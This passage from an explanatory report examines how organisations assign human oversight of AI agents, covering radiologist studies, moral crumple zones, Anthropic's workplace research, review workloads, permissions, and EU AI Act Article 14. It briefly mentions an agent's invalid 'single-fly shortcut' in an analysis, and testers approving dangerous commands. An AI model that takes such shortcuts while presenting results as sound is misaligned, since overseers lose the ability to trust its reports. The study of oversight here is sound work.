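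A similar dispute followed later outages on Amazon's shopping site. According to press reports that Fortune (2026) summarises, internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI didn't cause it. Outsiders can't tell whether the edit corrected a mistake or hid an embarrassing cause.

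## Who oversees: how the role is assigned and disputed

After an agent does damage, people argue about who should have prevented it. The answer depends largely on earlier decisions about who checks the agent's work, how much time they get and what they may refuse. If nobody makes those decisions deliberately, checking falls to whoever is using the agent. Some of the most careful research on this concerns older tools, and much of the newest research comes from a company that sells agents.

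### Radiologists who had the final say

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) studied radiologists using AI tools in three departments of a large US hospital: one diagnosed breast cancer, one diagnosed lung cancer, and one estimated bone age. In all three, the tools' results often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came without explanation, which left the radiologists less certain.

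Only the lung cancer radiologists consistently considered their AI tool's results. When the tool disagreed with them, they put extra work into relating its finding to what they could see for themselves. Radiologists in the other two departments didn't do this, and the tools had little influence on their final decisions. It would be true to say that a specialist made the final decision in every department, but that would hide how differently the radiologists treated the AI.

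The study is about how the radiologists worked, so it doesn't show whether engaging with the tool made their diagnoses more accurate. The tools also weren't agents. A radiologist could ignore them and still have their own reading of the scan, but someone who rejects an agent's work often has no substitute for it and may have to do the whole job again.

### The moral crumple zone

Passi and Singh warn that users of agents may become "moral crumple zones". The term comes from Madeleine Clare Elish's article *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which examines several accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

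One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but an indicator on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators took this to mean the valve was closed, and many accounts blamed them for the accident. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but they had just taken over from automation that normally did most of the flying.

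Elish chose well-known accidents to develop an idea, so her article doesn't show how often people are unfairly blamed. The idea is also easy to overuse, because someone can have little control over a system and still be careless with the control they have. To apply it fairly, an investigator needs to know what the person could see and do at the time. That information often stays private, as it did after the Amazon outage.

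Builders' wording can make it easier to blame users. Passi and Singh quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of ChatGPT's agent mode, in which the company told users "you're always in control" because the agent asks before consequential actions and they can interrupt it. OpenAI probably meant this as reassurance, but if users are always in control, any failure looks like their fault.

### How client companies divided the checking

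Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers, hedge funds and trucking companies. The interviews covered all kinds of AI use, not only agents. The companies had no common way of dividing up the job of checking the AI's work.

At one law firm, AI could write some first drafts that junior lawyers used to write, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). The firm worried that juniors who had never drafted such documents wouldn't be able to judge the AI's versions. It now has junior and senior lawyers review and revise the drafts together. This takes senior lawyers' time, but the firm is treating checking as a skill that people have to learn.

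Some other companies merged the roles of product manager, designer, developer and tester, so that one person could take a product from start to finish. This probably saves a lot of coordination, but it also removes a colleague whose job was to find the developer's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues, by contrast, recommend that whoever approves an agent's work should not benefit from approving it.

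Some people had to check AI output they had never agreed to check. Interviewees described "Claude grenades", long AI-generated texts that enthusiastic users send to colleagues. In one case, an employee sent the IT team seven pages of instructions. The sender may spend a few seconds on such a message, while each reader needs ten minutes or more to work out what it means. At ten minutes each, 100 recipients would spend nearly 17 hours on it.

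Companies also had to decide who would deal with cases the AI couldn't handle. An equipment manufacturer found that AI could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, but dropped the idea because it had no customer service staff who spoke them, so nobody there could solve the problems it would create.

A shortage of reviewers slowed other projects. *Anthropic describes current organizational situations* (De Villa, 2026) includes a ChatGPT summary of the study, which lists scarce expert review, security checks, scattered data and slow decisions among the obstacles. In one example, an accountant used AI to build a prototype for an audit process. Deploying it required an outside supplier, and months later nobody was using it. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some companies responded by moving staff to bottlenecks such as code review.

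These accounts come from interviews Anthropic's researchers held with Anthropic's customers. A company that had tried Claude and given up would not be in the sample. The researchers chose companies for variety, so the study can't show how common any arrangement is. The study also found that the most valued uses of AI often came with more reorganisation, but a manager who has just reorganised a department has a reason to say it was worthwhile. The complaints are more convincing, since a vendor has little to gain from publishing them and the interviews were anonymous.

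### Managing agents as a growing part of the job

Anthropic has also studied its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) says the researchers used personnel records, agent logs, calendars and Slack messages, and interviewed 17 employees.

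"Meta-work" means managing agents, which includes building tools to see what they are doing. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports for Fortune that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the share was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29%. His examples include writing specifications for runs with several agents, giving agents performance reviews, and having one agent review another's work.

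The 22% is a share of sessions, not of working time. If an employee went from 50 sessions a week to 100, their meta-work sessions would rise from five to 22, but their other sessions would also rise, from 45 to 78. More meta-work also doesn't necessarily mean more human oversight. An employee who sets up one agent to check another is managing agents, but may be doing it so that they can check less themselves.

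The pressure to do this is easy to understand. Hochstein cites the researchers' estimates of how long it would take an employee to read everything their agents produce in a week, at 250 words a minute:

| Department | Reading time | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
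| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

An engineer who spent all 40 hours reading would get through about 9% of the output. Much of it presumably isn't worth reading. But an employer that held engineers responsible for everything their agents wrote would be asking the impossible, unless it gave them another way to check the work.

Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Hochstein points out that their report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Some of the waiting must have been time when the person was reading the agent's work, which is what an overseer should be doing. A manager who tried to reduce the waiting could also reduce the time people spend on review.

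Agents also made it hard to decide what needed attention first. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Hochstein links this to an older argument in automation research that a good teammate needs some idea of what the other person is doing before interrupting them.

For some staff, managing agents replaced their previous job. One product design team used to write short texts for the company's website, including the greetings on Claude.ai. In spring 2026 the team started using AI for this, and its members moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude.

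Anthropic presents itself as a possible leading indicator for other employers. It is an unusual employer, because its staff make the product and one described constant pressure to "use Claude for everything". Employees at a company that expected less use of AI would probably spend less time managing it. Anthropic's logs are better evidence than people's guesses about their own time, but outsiders can't check them. The conclusion that human attention is scarce also suits Anthropic, which wants customers to let a second AI model approve actions.

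The company may also find it harder to train future overseers. The junior share of its technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and hiring managers now emphasise judgement and autonomy more. In Anthropic's 2025 study of its staff, some people already reported that junior colleagues asked them questions less often. Hochstein worries that if the industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually run out of senior ones. The law firm's joint reviews are one way to avoid this, but only if the firm keeps hiring junior lawyers.

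### Who may widen an agent's permissions

The person supervising an agent may have too much or too little say in its setup, including what it can access. The OpenAI staff who let Codex run any Python command made that choice themselves, some by mistake. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues couldn't choose the model because another team had set up the agent.

Some of the companies in *Working with AI* made these decisions centrally. Huxiu describes shared data stores and secure hosting platforms that let sales and operations staff query business data and build their own tools with AI. Salespeople then don't have to judge what access is safe, but someone still has to maintain the tools. The operations director of a large law firm considered building a recruitment tracker with AI, then realised that the recruitment managers would have to maintain it, while ready-made software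 cost only $30 to $100 a month.

Passi and Singh want organisations to name in advance who can revoke an agent's credentials. It would make sense to name who can extend them too, since extending them is often a small decision someone makes mid-task.

### Who signs for the work

A person who signs for an agent's work may know very little about how it was produced. At one law firm, two partners called in a legal assistant about his use of AI. He expected to lose his job, but the partners wanted to know how he wrote his prompts, because his AI-drafted letters were better than his colleagues'. He refused to share his method, which he considered his competitive advantage. The partners could check his letters but not how he produced them, and they couldn't train anyone else to do the same.

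He had good reason to be protective. Of the AI uses where interviewees said who benefited, 55% increased the company's output, 19% cut costs and only 7% directly benefited employees. One executive complained that staff wouldn't reveal how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week it saved walking their dogs. Employers who add work whenever AI saves time will probably learn less about how their staff use agents, which makes the agents harder to oversee.

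The person who signs off on AI-generated work can also be the only one who checks it. At another company, no one noticed that an AI-generated financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions until it reached the chief investment officer, who knew what the assumptions should have been and caught the mistake in time. Code reviewers described a similar problem to Newman and colleagues, in which code authors submitted AI-written changes that they couldn't explain.

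### Whether review counts as work

One company introduced an AI tool for approving documents, hoping to double its reviewers' output and cut the next year's hiring needs by more than 90%. Managers soon found it hard to persuade reviewers to take on twice the work. Some reviewers now finished a review in two minutes, while others still took more than ten. The managers considered offering gift cards to speed them up.

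A reviewer who spends two minutes on each document can handle 30 an hour, while one who spends ten minutes can handle at most six. The faster reviewer may be more skilled, or may be approving whatever the tool suggests. Managers can't tell which without comparing how many errors each reviewer misses, and gift cards for speed would reward skill and automatic approval equally.

Closer monitoring can add to this pressure. Some supervisors at the companies Anthropic studied started the day by reading AI-generated reports on each employee's workload and error rate, and could ask why someone had slowed down during a particular hour. An employee who stopped to investigate a suspicious result might have to justify the delay. Error rates could help careful reviewers defend their pace, but only if those rates include mistakes that nobody noticed at the time.

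Passi and Singh argue that organisations should treat oversight as part of the job, with its own time, training and staff, instead of adding it informally to a full workload. For example, the tutors had to review an AI assistant's conversations on top of their teaching. But counting review hours as work isn't enough if managers then judge reviewers by how few hours they use.

### Whether the overseer may stop the work

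Most agents have a stop button, but an employee also needs the authority to use it. A physician who watches a diagnostic AI during a clinical trial clearly has that authority, but an office worker may not have it when their employer is counting on an agent to meet a deadline.

In *Working with AI*, five companies reported pushing out employees who would not adopt AI. A company can reasonably require employees to use AI and still welcome their stopping an agent that has gone wrong. But employees who have seen colleagues pushed out for resisting AI may hesitate to object even when they have found a real problem.

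Experts are in a particularly difficult position because companies need them to write the prompts, design the process and judge the results for agents that put their jobs at risk. One interviewee said that cooperating with such a project would amount to building their own coffin. Experts are often the best qualified to say that an agent isn't ready, but managers may discount their objections as self-interested.

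Passi and Singh list the powers that an organisation should assign to particular people: to halt an agent, demand a rerun, inspect its trace, escalate a concern, or contest a result before anyone relies on it. The list is useful because someone may have some of these powers but not others. The biologists who found the single-fly shortcut could inspect the trace and reject the analysis. A clerk might be able to report a problem but not stop the result from reaching a customer.

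### Sharing the burden between builders and deployers

Passi and Singh think companies often use "human in the loop" to make one person responsible for a system that nobody designed to be supervised. They want builders and deployers to take on much more of the work. In their view, builders should explain what each setting does and let users click on part of an agent's output to see the steps behind it. Builders should also tailor what they show to each user, so that an expert on a risky task gets detailed records while a beginner gets alerts and simpler summaries.

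Deployers should negotiate access to logs and a right to independent assessment before they adopt an agent, so that they don't depend on the vendor's goodwill after a failure. They should also define in advance what counts as an incident. Passi and Singh would count an invalid method or an unauthorised use of a tool, even if no data leaked and the result looked right.

Under this arrangement, individual overseers would still need expertise and have to act on what they find, but they would no longer have to make up for a missing log or an impossible workload. The proposal is fair, but it doesn't settle how much responsibility each party should bear when something goes wrong. A builder could blame the permissions the deployer set, the deployer could blame the user's instructions, and the user could blame the product's defaults, and all three could be partly right.

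### Anthropic's case against mandatory approval

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic argues that it is too early for regulators to prescribe how people must interact with agents. It particularly opposes requiring people to approve every action, which it says would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would rather regulators ask whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. It also wants developers to monitor agents after release, give users trustworthy information about what agents are doing, and train models to recognise when they are uncertain.

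Anthropic's objection is strong, although the company has an interest in opposing a rule like this, which would slow its product and conflict with auto mode. In its later experiment, paid testers followed this kind of procedure and approved most of the dangerous commands. A regulator who required it could get millions of approvals that offer little protection.

The alternative role is harder to define. The overseer has to notice when intervention matters and know enough to intervene well, rather than answer each prompt. The session records are only weak evidence that people already work this way. Anthropic expects the shift to monitoring to be slower or to take a different form in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

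A rule that requires approval is at least easy to enforce, since an inspector can look for a record of each approval. Checking that people are "in a position" to intervene would take more effort, and might involve planting errors to see whether anyone catches them.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

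- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs of malfunction
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure

Article 26 separately requires deployers to give the oversight role to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The law therefore places most of the duty on companies and treats the overseer as someone who needs their help. Passi and Singh want something similar, and the requirements largely match their four conditions for effective oversight.

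Anthropic's objection hardly applies to Article 14, which doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

The weakest item on the list is awareness of automation bias. Research on older automation found that training and instructions did not prevent this bias, so a deployer could warn its staff about it, document the warning, and still have overseers who approve nearly everything. The authority to override a result is more valuable, provided staff also have time to work out when to use it.

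Companies don't have to meet these requirements yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus amendment has postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). European data protection law already restricts some fully automated decisions about people, but it doesn't give overseers the same set of powers.

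Even then, Article 14 will not cover most of the people in the studies of programming agents, because the Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by what people use them for. An agent that ranks job applicants will generally count as high-risk, while one that edits an online shop's code generally will not. The employer of the shop's developers will decide how much time and authority they have to check the agent.
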